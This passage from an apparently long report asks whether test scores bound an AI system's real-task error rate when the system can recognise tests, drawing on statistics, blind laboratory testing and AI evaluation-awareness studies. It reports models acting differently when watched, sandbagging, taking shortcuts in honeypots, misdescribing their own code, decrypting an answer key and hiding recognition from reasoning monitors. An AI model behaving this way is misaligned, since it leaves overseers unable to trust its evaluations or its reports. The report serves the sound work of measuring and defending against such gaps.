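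However, a system with an e_T of 19% would do badly on the test. The way to find how high e_R can be after a good score is to suppose that a system errs only on the items it is surest are real. Its e_T is then the share of tests it wrongly places in that group, and its e_R is the share of real tasks it rightly places there. The highest e_R for a given e_T is therefore the share of real tasks that the best detector can pick out while mistaking a share e_T of the tests for real. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) plots the share of real tasks missed, 1 − e_R, against e_T and calls the resulting curve the trade-off function. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that a bound with a multiple and a constant is equivalent to limiting this curve with straight lines.

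For the normal model, the formula in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) becomes

highest e_R = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e_T) + μ)

where μ is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With an AUROC of 0.89 and an e_T of 0.99%, the highest possible e_R is 28%.

Other patterns of recognition with the same AUROC give very different results.

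| What the best detector can see (AUROC 0.89 in every row) | Upper bound on e_R after 300 error-free tests |
|---|---|
| A mark on 78% of tests that no real task has | 4.5% |
| A cue that is right for 89% of each kind of item | 8.0% |
| Normally distributed scores | 28% |
| A mark on 78% of real tasks that no test has | 78% |

A mark on the tests does the least harm, because the 22% of tests without it still show how the system handles items that look real. The worst case is a mark that appears only on real tasks, since the tests then give no information about how the system handles marked items. An AUROC close to 0.5 therefore isn't necessarily reassuring. If 5% of real tasks carry a mark that no test has, and nothing else separates the items, the AUROC is only 0.525, but the system could get every marked task wrong.

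Privacy researchers have the same problem with membership inference, which means guessing whether a record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest with an attack that is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat.

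They also examined a simple real attack that was right 60% of the time overall. It was right only 48% of the time for the 1% of examples it rated most likely to be in the training data, but every time for the 1% it rated least likely. An average hides this difference between confident "member" and confident "non-member" guesses, which also separates the top and bottom rows of the table above. *ImpMIA* (2025) also reports two attacks that both had an AUROC of about 0.81, one of which failed at low false-positive rates.

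Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The operator needs the same kind of number, with the false-positive rate set to the bound on e_T. After 300 error-free items, that number is the share of real tasks the system could identify while mistaking only 0.99% of tests for real tasks. A study of evaluation awareness that reports only AUROC doesn't provide this number.

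A detector's AUROC gives a lower bound on TV. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) discusses the inequality AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, which holds for every detector, so an AUROC of 0.89 implies a TV of at least 53 points. If no detector does better, TV is also at most 78 points.

According to the same paper, detection gets much easier when a detector can judge several items from one source together. In the normal model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.60 on single items reaches about 0.90 if it sees 25 independent items and knows that they are either all tests or all real. An operator who sends test items in blocks gives the system this advantage.

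### How much recognition a claim can withstand

The operator will rarely know Lambda but can calculate how large it would have to be for a claim to fail. This threshold, the *breakdown factor*, is the claimed limit on e_R divided by the upper bound on e_T. For a claim that e_R is at most 5%, based on 300 error-free items, the breakdown factor is 5% / 0.99%, or about 5.

| Test result | Upper bound on e_T | Claim of 1% | Claim of 5% | Claim of 10% |
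|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in 300 | 0.99% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| One error in 300 | 1.57% | fails already | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| No errors in 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 | 50 | 100 |

A claim of 1% from 300 items has no margin, because it requires the real tasks to be essentially the same as the tests. A claim of 5% would still hold if the real tasks were three times as difficult, but not if the system also judged real tasks to be real twice as often as it judged tests to be real. If a share delta of the real tasks has no counterpart among the tests, the operator must subtract delta from the claimed limit before dividing. For the 5% claim, a delta of 2% lowers the breakdown factor from 5 to 3, and a delta of 5% lowers it to zero.

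Statisticians have developed similar measures for other purposes. *The s-value* (2021) measures the smallest change in a population that would reverse the sign of an estimated effect. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) studies a related measure and distinguishes such measures from classical robust statistics, such as the "breakdown point", which deal with outliers in a sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses a factor like Lambda to forecast the worst outcomes of AI agents. If extreme outcomes are at most nine times as common in real use as in testing, it forecasts the worst of 10,000 real runs as if there were 90,000.

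An operator can sometimes show that Lambda exceeds the breakdown factor. If any classifier labels a share a of the real tasks and a share b of the tests as real, Lambda is at least a/b. For example, if the operator's own classifier, trained only on the inputs, labels 50% of real tasks and 5% of tests as real, Lambda is at least 10. The ratio bound then no longer supports the 5% claim, although the claim may still be true. If the classifier can't tell the items apart, Lambda may still exceed the breakdown factor, because the system may be better at distinguishing them.

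## What happened when people and laboratories could recognise the tests?

Laboratories have generally made more errors when samples arrived as ordinary work than when they knew the same samples were tests. In the comparison with the most complete figures, the error rate was about four times as high.

A *declared test* is one that the person or laboratory being tested knows is a test, and a *blind test* is one disguised as ordinary work. Laboratory staff often call these "open" and "double-blind" tests. If a tester sends identical samples both ways, the two sets are equally difficult, so any difference in errors comes mostly from how the laboratory handled them. Dividing the blind error rate by the declared one then shows how far the declared score understates errors in ordinary work.

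### The same samples, declared and blind

Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent the same samples to up to 42 certified laboratories both as declared tests and disguised as routine patient specimens. A result was unacceptable if it was off by more than 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10%, whichever was greater. Laboratories returned unacceptable results for 4.5% of the declared samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones, a rate 3.9 times as high.

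Laboratories varied widely around this average. In the first phase of the study, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on the blind samples than on the declared ones, and the other nine showed no clear difference. Seven of the 13 passed on the declared samples but would have failed on the blind ones, and two of those seven had discrepancies large enough to warrant further investigation.

Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts on declared samples, but that most of the differences are clinically insignificant and would rarely change whether a laboratory passes. This is partly because the pass mark is 80%, so a laboratory whose errors rise from 4.5% to 17.7% still passes. That may be acceptable to a regulator who wants to find the worst laboratories, but 4.5% would be a badly misleading estimate of errors on patients' blood.

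The US Environmental Protection Agency made a similar comparison for lead in dust and paint. In the pilot study reported in EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001), the agency had twelve customers of accredited laboratories slip prepared samples into their next batch of real ones. The prepared samples came from the same batches as a recent round of declared tests, which the laboratories had usually analysed less than 30 days before the first blind round. Every laboratory's declared results had been acceptable, but about 11% of the blind results (29) fell outside the limits used for the declared round.

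The ratio of the blind error rate to the declared error rate is infinite because there were no errors on declared samples, but very few declared samples were analysed. Each laboratory analysed only one of each of three types, which makes at most 36 in all. With no errors in 36 results, the 95% upper bound on the declared error rate is 8%, so the true ratio could be as low as about 1.4. The blind errors were also concentrated, with all 11 unacceptable paint results coming from three of the ten laboratories that analysed paint.

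Some of the most extreme blind results turned out to be laboratory reporting errors. EPA kept them in one version of its analysis because a customer would have used the reported number to decide whether a building was contaminated. This is sensible for estimating errors in ordinary work, but it means the gap may include paperwork errors as well as less careful chemistry.

Two older studies of urine drug tests had similar results. In one, *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples* (LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues, 1977), hospital administrators and officials at methadone centres sent simulated samples to their usual laboratories as if they came from patients. The same laboratories received identical samples by post as part of an official testing programme. Most did acceptably on the posted samples, but many did poorly on the disguised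 ones.

Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988), in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*, sent declared and blind samples to 50 volunteer commercial laboratories. Some samples contained drugs at levels typical of casual use, and others contained none. The laboratories were less accurate on the blind samples, where they appeared to miss drugs more often. Davis and colleagues warn that they had considerable difficulty running the blind tests and comparing the results with those from the declared tests, so the study is better evidence that accuracy differed than of how much it differed.

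Laboratories have a motive to take extra care with official tests, since a wrong answer can bring penalties. *Evaluation of mycology laboratory proficiency testing*, which compares declared and blind identification of fungi in New York State, argues that the declared format allows and encourages staff to take extra precautions. The declared score may therefore measure a laboratory's best work instead of its typical work. None of these comparisons records what the staff did differently. The US rule mentioned earlier requires that test samples go to the usual people and get the usual number of repeat measurements, which suggests regulators suspect that some laboratories would otherwise choose special staff or repeat measurements more often.

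### Blind cases in forensic laboratories

A declared test mostly covers the analysis itself, but an ordinary criminal case also involves evidence storage, request forms and handling by several people. A blind test can expose mistakes at any of these stages. ANZPAA's *Double Blind System Testing*, guidance for forensic laboratories from an Australian and New Zealand policing agency, recommends blind tests for estimating error rates relevant to casework but acknowledges that they are hard to organise.

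The Houston Forensic Science Center began adding invented cases to its analysts' work in 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts had completed 901 of them by the end of 2018, all satisfactorily. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were taking part in a check of a colleague's conclusion. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861, or about 6%. Because every case was completed satisfactorily, results did not visibly differ between recognised and unrecognised cases. If the 810 unrecognised cases are independent, they give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of unsatisfactory results.

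However, some work rated "satisfactory" contained mistakes. In one case, an analyst extracted only some of the text messages on a phone. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work on a drug package, and the drug analysis then voided that request. A declared test of drug chemistry would probably not have included a fingerprint request. The laboratory changed its procedures after each case.

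Blind tests also expose mistakes by the people who prepare them. One analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it.

Making the test cases look real was one of the hardest parts. Analysts recognised 11% of the invented drug cases and 3% of the toxicology cases. They noticed handwriting too neat for a police officer, and a crowbar with fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. The quality staff began to write more messily or with the wrong hand. Analysts who spotted a test received a Starbucks gift card, and those who mistook a real case for a test paid a dollar. This scheme helped the laboratory find out which tests analysts had recognised,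 but Hundl and colleagues say it also made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

The cost varied widely by type of evidence. In 2018 the laboratory spent $28,901 on supplies for blind toxicology cases, compared with $1,765 for bought-in declared tests. Blind firearms cases needed no extra spending on supplies, since staff could fire guns the laboratory already had. Labour was a larger obstacle, and Hundl and colleagues suggest having at least two full-time staff. The laboratory also needed police officers to lend their names to false requests, and had to keep invented DNA profiles and fingerprints out of national databases. CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, lists eight obstacles to blind testing, including the need for procedures to ensure that nobody releases a test result as a real case.

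### When the items differ as well

Comparing declared and blind tests that use different items can mislead, as it does in firearms examination. Examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them, and may answer "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 blind cases at the Houston laboratory. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun, but they often answered "inconclusive".

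Declared tests usually show very low error rates too. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) puts them at 1% or less on tests from Collaborative Testing Services, a major commercial provider. The company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. In 2023, however, the company sent out a set in which none of the four questioned bullets came from the same gun as the known one. One was an easy case because it came from a different type of gun, and the table includes the other three.

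| Test | Answers | Right | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, Houston, same gun | 386 | 69% | 31% | 0% |
| Blind, Houston, different guns | 143 | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Declared, 2023, different guns | 840 | 32% | 48% | 19% |

On these figures, examiners did worse when they knew they were being tested, probably because the items and procedures differed. In Houston, two examiners had to agree on each conclusion, and the laboratory deliberately included some poor-quality items it expected to be inconclusive. Declared error rates also ranged from under 1% to 19% across sets from the same company, a much larger difference than the fourfold one for blood lead. An easy declared test can therefore mislead more than a declared test of realistic difficulty, even if examiners take the same care with both.

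The treatment of inconclusive answers matters as much. Houston's examiners gave inconclusive answers on 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite true answer, or 43%. Neuman and colleagues report 40.3% because they divide by all 558 determinations, including 29 on items that were unsuitable or insufficient for comparison. They count an inconclusive answer as acceptable if it follows the field's standards, which makes the error rate zero. But a court that needs to know whether two bullets came from one gun still gets no answer. Declared tests give little idea of how often examiners give inconclusive answers, because the consensus answer on those tests is usually definite.

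### Threat images at airports

Threat image projection falls between a declared and a blind test. Screeners know that tests are coming but not when, and some images look so artificial that screeners can tell they are tests.

The software typically inserts an image of a threat into the pictures of 1–4% of cabin bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied its use at a European airport in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The software there drew on libraries of about 1,000 images, mostly of bombs, and placed them at random positions in the pictures of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted it. If it did, the screener must inspect the picture again without the inserted image, because the bag could still contain a real threat.

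Random placement produces some odd images, such as a bomb that appears to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lies at an angle while everything around it lies flat. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had professional screeners rate a sample of images for such artefacts. They found at least one in 24% of the images, with a rate of 7% for threats in bags and 45% for threats among loose items in a tray. Including implausible scenarios raised the overall figure to 34%. A later paper by the same researchers gives a figure of one in six, based on the same ratings, which is roughly the share of images affected by each of the two main kinds of artefact, odd placement and odd alignment.

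In that later paper, Riz à Porta and colleagues tested whether artefacts make threats easier to find. They gave 83 screeners a simulated task using 600 of the rated images, each shown to some screeners with the threat and to others without it. Poor alignment made threats easier to find, and they estimated from their model that the miss rate for poorly aligned threats would be 6.5 percentage points higher if the alignment looked natural. Odd placement had no clear effect. Most images have no alignment artefact, so removing all such artefacts would raise the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%, a ratio of 1.1.

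Buser and colleagues had a better check on the scores because their airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. They compared 1,184 of these covert tests with four years of data on about 1.2 million inserted images. Screeners who scored higher on the inserted images also found more of the real items, and their odds of passing a covert test were about 46% higher for each standard deviation increase in score. An earlier study had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

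But the scores overstated how much screeners found. They detected 79% of the items in covert tests and a larger share of the inserted images. If they caught about 90% of the inserted images, roughly the level scores fluctuated around during the study, their miss rate was about twice as high in the covert tests. Artefacts probably explain only a small part of this difference. The covert items may have been harder to see, since nobody matched the two sets for difficulty. Buser and colleagues consider the scores valid for comparing screeners, or one screener's work over time, but warn against expecting someone who detects 90% of inserted images to detect 90% of real threats. An operator who wants to know the real error rate needs scores that match the detection rate for real threats, and a correlation can't establish that they do.

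Even comparing screeners takes many images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. Reaching 0.7, a common minimum, took 93 images per screener in the first half-year. In the last half-year it took 189, because most screeners were scoring so high that their scores differed little. The data cannot show whether they had become more skilled or had become familiar with the images, of which the airport replaced as few as 10% a year.

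In paid online labelling, a small pool of control questions can also become recognisable through reuse, as Checco, Bates and Demartini note in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*.

### Why the ratios don't carry over to AI systems

When testers sent laboratories matching samples both as declared tests and as apparently routine work, the declared tests consistently made the laboratories look better than they were. The size of this effect is much less clear. Only the blood-lead study gives a usable ratio from a large set of matched samples, and the airport's rough factor of two does not separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of its difficulty.

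The blood-lead figures are equally consistent with blind testing multiplying the error rate by 3.9 and with it adding 13.2 percentage points. Applying these to the operator's 0.99% bound on e_T gives 3.9% and 14.2% respectively for the real tasks. The two readings agree for a laboratory with a declared error rate of 4.5%, but differ when errors on declared tests are very rare, as they are for the operator. We can't tell from the published averages which reading is closer to the truth.

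An average over many laboratories is also a poor guide to one AI system. The right ratio is close to one if the system resembles the nine laboratories that showed no clear difference, but it could be far above 3.9 if the system resembles the two with gross discrepancies. A hospital that sends its work to several laboratories may get a ratio near the average, but an operator who gives all 10,000 tasks to one system gets that system's ratio.

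The gap in people probably reflects the difference between their best work and their usual work. A laboratory can repeat a measurement or assign its most careful analyst, but it has few reasons to get patients' results wrong on purpose, and customers may complain if it does. An AI system might put the same effort into every item, and then recognising a test would not change its error rate. Or it might behave like the misaligned coding assistant in the earlier example, which wrote secure code only on tests. The human data don't limit how large the gap could be for such a system, so the operator still needs the ratio bound.

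These studies compare tests that people knew were tests with tests that they mostly took for ordinary work. An operator who hides test items among real tasks is aiming for the second condition but may only partly achieve it. The relevant ratio then depends on how often the system recognises a test and what it does when it recognises one. Both have to be measured on AI systems.

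## Can current AI systems recognise tests, and does their behaviour change?

Recent AI models can tell many tests from real use, and some behave differently when they do, though not always better. When OpenAI researchers compared six models in a safety test and in similar real work, all six did worse in the test.

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being evaluated. A model may recognise a test without saying so, and even a model that says so may behave as it would have anyway. Recognition undermines the operator's estimate of the real-task error rate only if it changes the model's answers. That change is hard to measure, so many studies instead measure whether models can recognise tests or whether they mention them.

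### Telling a test from real use

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall, against 0.5 for guessing. It reached 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools over many steps. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77, slightly below human reviewers, who scored 0.81.

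*EvalDetectBench* repeats the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A judge model reads each transcript and answers up to five questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test. Questions that work for one judge can be nearly useless for another, so the researchers choose a separate set for each. Using a fifth of the transcripts, they try every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 and keep the best.

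Across 12 judges, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. A judge could achieve some of this from the transcript type alone. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, so a judge that called every chat a test and every agentic session real would score 0.60. However, the "real" transcripts include 20 sets of red-teaming prompts, which people write to provoke a model into misbehaving, and a judge could reasonably call those tests, which would lower its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on the older collection and 0.76 on this one, so an operator can't infer from either figure how well it would recognise other test items.

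The model that wrote a transcript also affects how it is judged. Each judge mostly reads its own attempts at the tests, while the real transcripts come from a mixture of models, so it could separate the two groups partly by writing style. To measure this effect, the researchers took real sessions written by six models and had each of the six judge all of them. Every judge found the sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. On average, 41% of the judges' answers about those sessions pointed to a test, compared with 53% for GPT models' sessions and 60% for Gemini models'.

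None of these sessions was a test, yet the writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. The researchers then kept only the user's first message and had each judge write its own reply. The effect shrank by 63%, which suggests it came mainly from the models' style rather than what the users had asked.

Correcting for this bias raises the AUROCs by 0.03 to 0.07, so the uncorrected range of 0.76 to 0.89 may be too low. But part of the gain may be an artefact. Five yes-or-no answers allow only six possible scores, so many test transcripts have the same score as real ones. The correction shifts only the real transcripts' scores, and even a small shift breaks these ties.

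Newer models recognised tests better in every closed model family. Google's AUROC rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released eight months later. OpenAI's rose from 0.78 for GPT-4.1 to 0.83 for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but this compares the small Claude Haiku 4.5 with larger models, so the gain may reflect model size as much as release date. All three companies have since released stronger models, and recognition seems to have kept improving. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of the latest OpenAI models, quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

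Judges can disagree about the same cue. One transcript contains a request for a spreadsheet of profits and losses, and a note that someone will grade the final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this note as decisive evidence of a test. GPT-5.4 called the task practical, on the grounds that real work also gets reviewed.

Models also tend to mistake real tasks for tests. Needham and colleagues found that all their models guessed "test" too often. This can help the operator, because a system that takes more care when it thinks it is being tested will also take more care with those real tasks. In the earlier example, a system that recognised 90% of tests and mistook 10% of real tasks for tests had an inflation factor of 9, which gave a bound of 8.9% on e_R. If it mistook 50% of real tasks instead, the factor would fall to 5 and the bound to 5.0%.

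*EvalDetectBench* treats its results as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked. This is reasonable if the judges answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The judges also have an advantage over a system doing the task because they read the whole transcript, while the system has to recognise the test before it finishes answering.

### Saying so

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers commonly use another model to check that reasoning for remarks that the task looks like a test. This method misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5%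 of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. The rate of unprompted remarks about being evaluated fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the same two versions. Anyone who tracked only those remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen.

Such remarks can emerge without training on safety tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a training stage of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that preceded safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that someone was testing its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, which measure what a model can do, the share stayed at zero. But in both kinds of test, the model came to reason more about hidden graders and scoring, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call "metagaming". The operator's test items resemble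 capability tests, so a system could pass them without remarking that someone is testing its alignment and still reason about how someone will grade its answers.

In one of the alignment tests, which tempted the model to falsify a log, metagaming appeared in 54.9% of runs late in this stage and in 2.7% of runs with the released model. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell these two explanations apart. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

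Researchers can also look for recognition in a model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed transcripts of automated safety audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5.

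The post's main complaint, stated in its title, is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an operator couldn't use the 43% to correct a test score.

It is also hard to judge how reliable such readings are, because there is normally no record of which prompts a model recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to provide one. They first trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weights model, on about 164,000 invented documents about a company whose models add a section sign to an answer whenever they believe it is part of an evaluation. They then trained it not to discuss evaluations or the sign in its written reasoning. The resulting model adds the sign when it recognises a test but seldom mentions the test in its reasoning.

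When the prompt identified it as one of the fictional company's models, the model marked 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 14.8% of its answers in real chats. It marked only 2.8% of its answers on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

MMLU questions hidden among ordinary chats would be almost useless as test items for this model. About 85% of the chats carry no mark, compared with 0.3% of the MMLU answers, so the inflation factor would be at least 280. Even a perfect score on 300 such questions would set no upper limit on the real-task error rate, e_R.

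Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the marks from the model's internal activity before it wrote them. They used ten linear probes, which look for a fixed pattern in the activity, and two newer methods that translate the activity into words or answer questions about it. None did consistently better than chance. This may be partly because the model learned the marker from fiction and might attach it to anything that resembles an exam question. But its use of the marker doesn't depend only on format. When the prompt also stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the marking rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5.0% to 94.3%.

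According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. This would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. Anthropic also warns that models may have a better understanding of how people monitor them than researchers think. The company is making its tests more realistic but plans to keep developing other arguments for safety.

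### Acting differently

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' success rates in a safety test with their success rates in comparable real cases, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. They looked at long tasks in which an AI agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

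The models often recognised the test. Infobae reports that their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. But their success depended more on what they thought the test was for. When they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they wrongly inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction may fail because it thinks it has to ignore the warning to pass.

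These figures alone don't establish that the wrong belief caused the failures, because a confusing case could cause both. Hsu and Arnesen therefore also varied what they told the models. Telling them that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially in opposite directions.

The size of the gap is less certain than its cause. The researchers matched test cases with real ones only approximately, so some of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. As with the airport screeners, test scores can rank models fairly well and still be a poor estimate of how often each one fails.

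The reported figures also imply that the inflation factor between this test and real work is at least 76.5/43, or about 1.8, for every model. At least 76.5% of each model's real cases contained no mention of an evaluation, compared with at most 43% of its test cases. These models did worse in the test than in real work, but a system that could tell the cases apart equally well might use that ability to do better in the test.

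A smaller experiment with a different model found a change in that direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat by taking a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

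The experiment took a couple of days, and its author, peralice, calls it very tentative. The post's title originally called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice is no longer sure this is true and has changed the title. The comparison covers one added line in one environment, and both versions are tests. If Fable 5.2 suspected the honeypot even without the line, its rate in real work could be higher than 34%.

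Other results in the same post make a low rate of detected cheating less reassuring. Fable 5.2 took almost no shortcuts in most of peralice's other honeypots, but it exploited a flaw in a task from an ordinary coding benchmark. In some honeypot runs, the graders' reports of cheating at first looked mistaken because the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether telling a model that it is in a test changes its behaviour. One possible reason is that the line given to Fable 5.2 also indicates what the benchmark measures. That comes close to naming the objective, and naming the objective did change the models' behaviour in OpenAI's study. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same line had little effect on Fable 5.1.

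Other evidence on whether awareness of evaluation changes behaviour is also mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of evaluation made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding awareness made it less common. Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which the size and direction of such effects varied between models, and a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing remarks about evaluation had little or no effect on the answers.

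Training can also produce a model that behaves worse when there are signs it will be graded. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this "Hacker Opus" was no worse than the regular model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, but would do such things when the prompt announced a grade and a grader was clearly visible.

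Models may also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, the model learns that a score above a threshold will block its deployment. The released version of o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% before its safety training. Recognising a test can also affect how a model reaches its answers. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the BrowseComp answer key (Anthropic, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, 2026).

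### Which kind of gap makes the bound unsafe

If a system's error rate on tests is higher or lower than on real tasks, the test score is a poor estimate of the real error rate. An upper bound on the real error rate is unsafe only if the system does better on tests than on real tasks. The table gives an example of a gap in each direction, assuming that the number of errors on the 300 test items is exactly the number expected from e_T.

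| e_T | e_R | Errors on 300 tests | Upper bound on e_T | Wrong real answers the score predicts | Expected wrong real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 30 | 13.3% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2% | 10% | 6 | 3.9% | 200 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the estimate is five times too high, but e_R is still below the bound. The operator may reject a good system or pay for unnecessary checks. In the second row, e_R is more than twice the bound, and an operator who accepts up to 4% errors would accept a system that gets 10% of real tasks wrong.

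The operator can't tell from the score which row applies, but the kind of test gives some indication. The models in OpenAI's study did badly when they misunderstood what they had to do to pass. That mistake is less likely with a factual question, where passing means giving the right answer. A gap like the one OpenAI found therefore seems less likely on the operator's test items than in a test of how agents respond to warnings. Sandbagging could still raise e_T, but a system whose goal is to keep the work has a reason to do well on tests.

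The behavioural studies also mostly measure choices, such as whether a model heeds a warning or takes a shortcut. They don't establish how much more accurate a model's answers become when it recognises a test. A system that skips steps on long or tedious tasks could make fewer mistakes on the items it expects someone to grade.

### One test item among many real tasks

These studies mostly concern whole conversations or tasks, not single test items mixed into real work. A single item may contain fewer clues that it is a test. The models that Needham and colleagues tested were much better at recognising tests in agentic transcripts than in chats, and a short question with a short answer is more like a chat.

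A test item can stand out from the work around it. *EvalDetectBench* describes an early case from 2024 in which Claude 3 Opus, asked to retrieve a piece of information, speculated that someone had inserted the material "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". An operator who places an exam question among a company's invoices gives the system the same kind of clue.

The operator's test items are also rare, which makes it harder for a system to be confident that any one item is a test. Suppose a cue is right for 89% of tests and 89% of real tasks. It correctly marks 267 of the 300 test items as tests, but also marks 1,100 of the 10,000 real tasks as tests, so only about one marked item in five is a test. A system that judged these odds correctly, and took extra care only when an item was more likely than not to be a test, would never take extra care. Its test score would be a fair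 guide to its performance on the real tasks, if the tests and real tasks were equally difficult. The operator can't rely on this, because a system might take extra care at a one-in-five chance of a test, or overestimate how often people test it, as Needham and colleagues' models did.

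## Can test items be made indistinguishable from real tasks?

Nobody has a general way to make test items indistinguishable from real tasks for AI systems. Developers can copy real work closely enough to fool some detectors, but copied work usually lacks known answers. In one branch of quantum computing, a client can hide tests perfectly because the server runs each computation without learning what it is.

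### Rebuilding real work as tests

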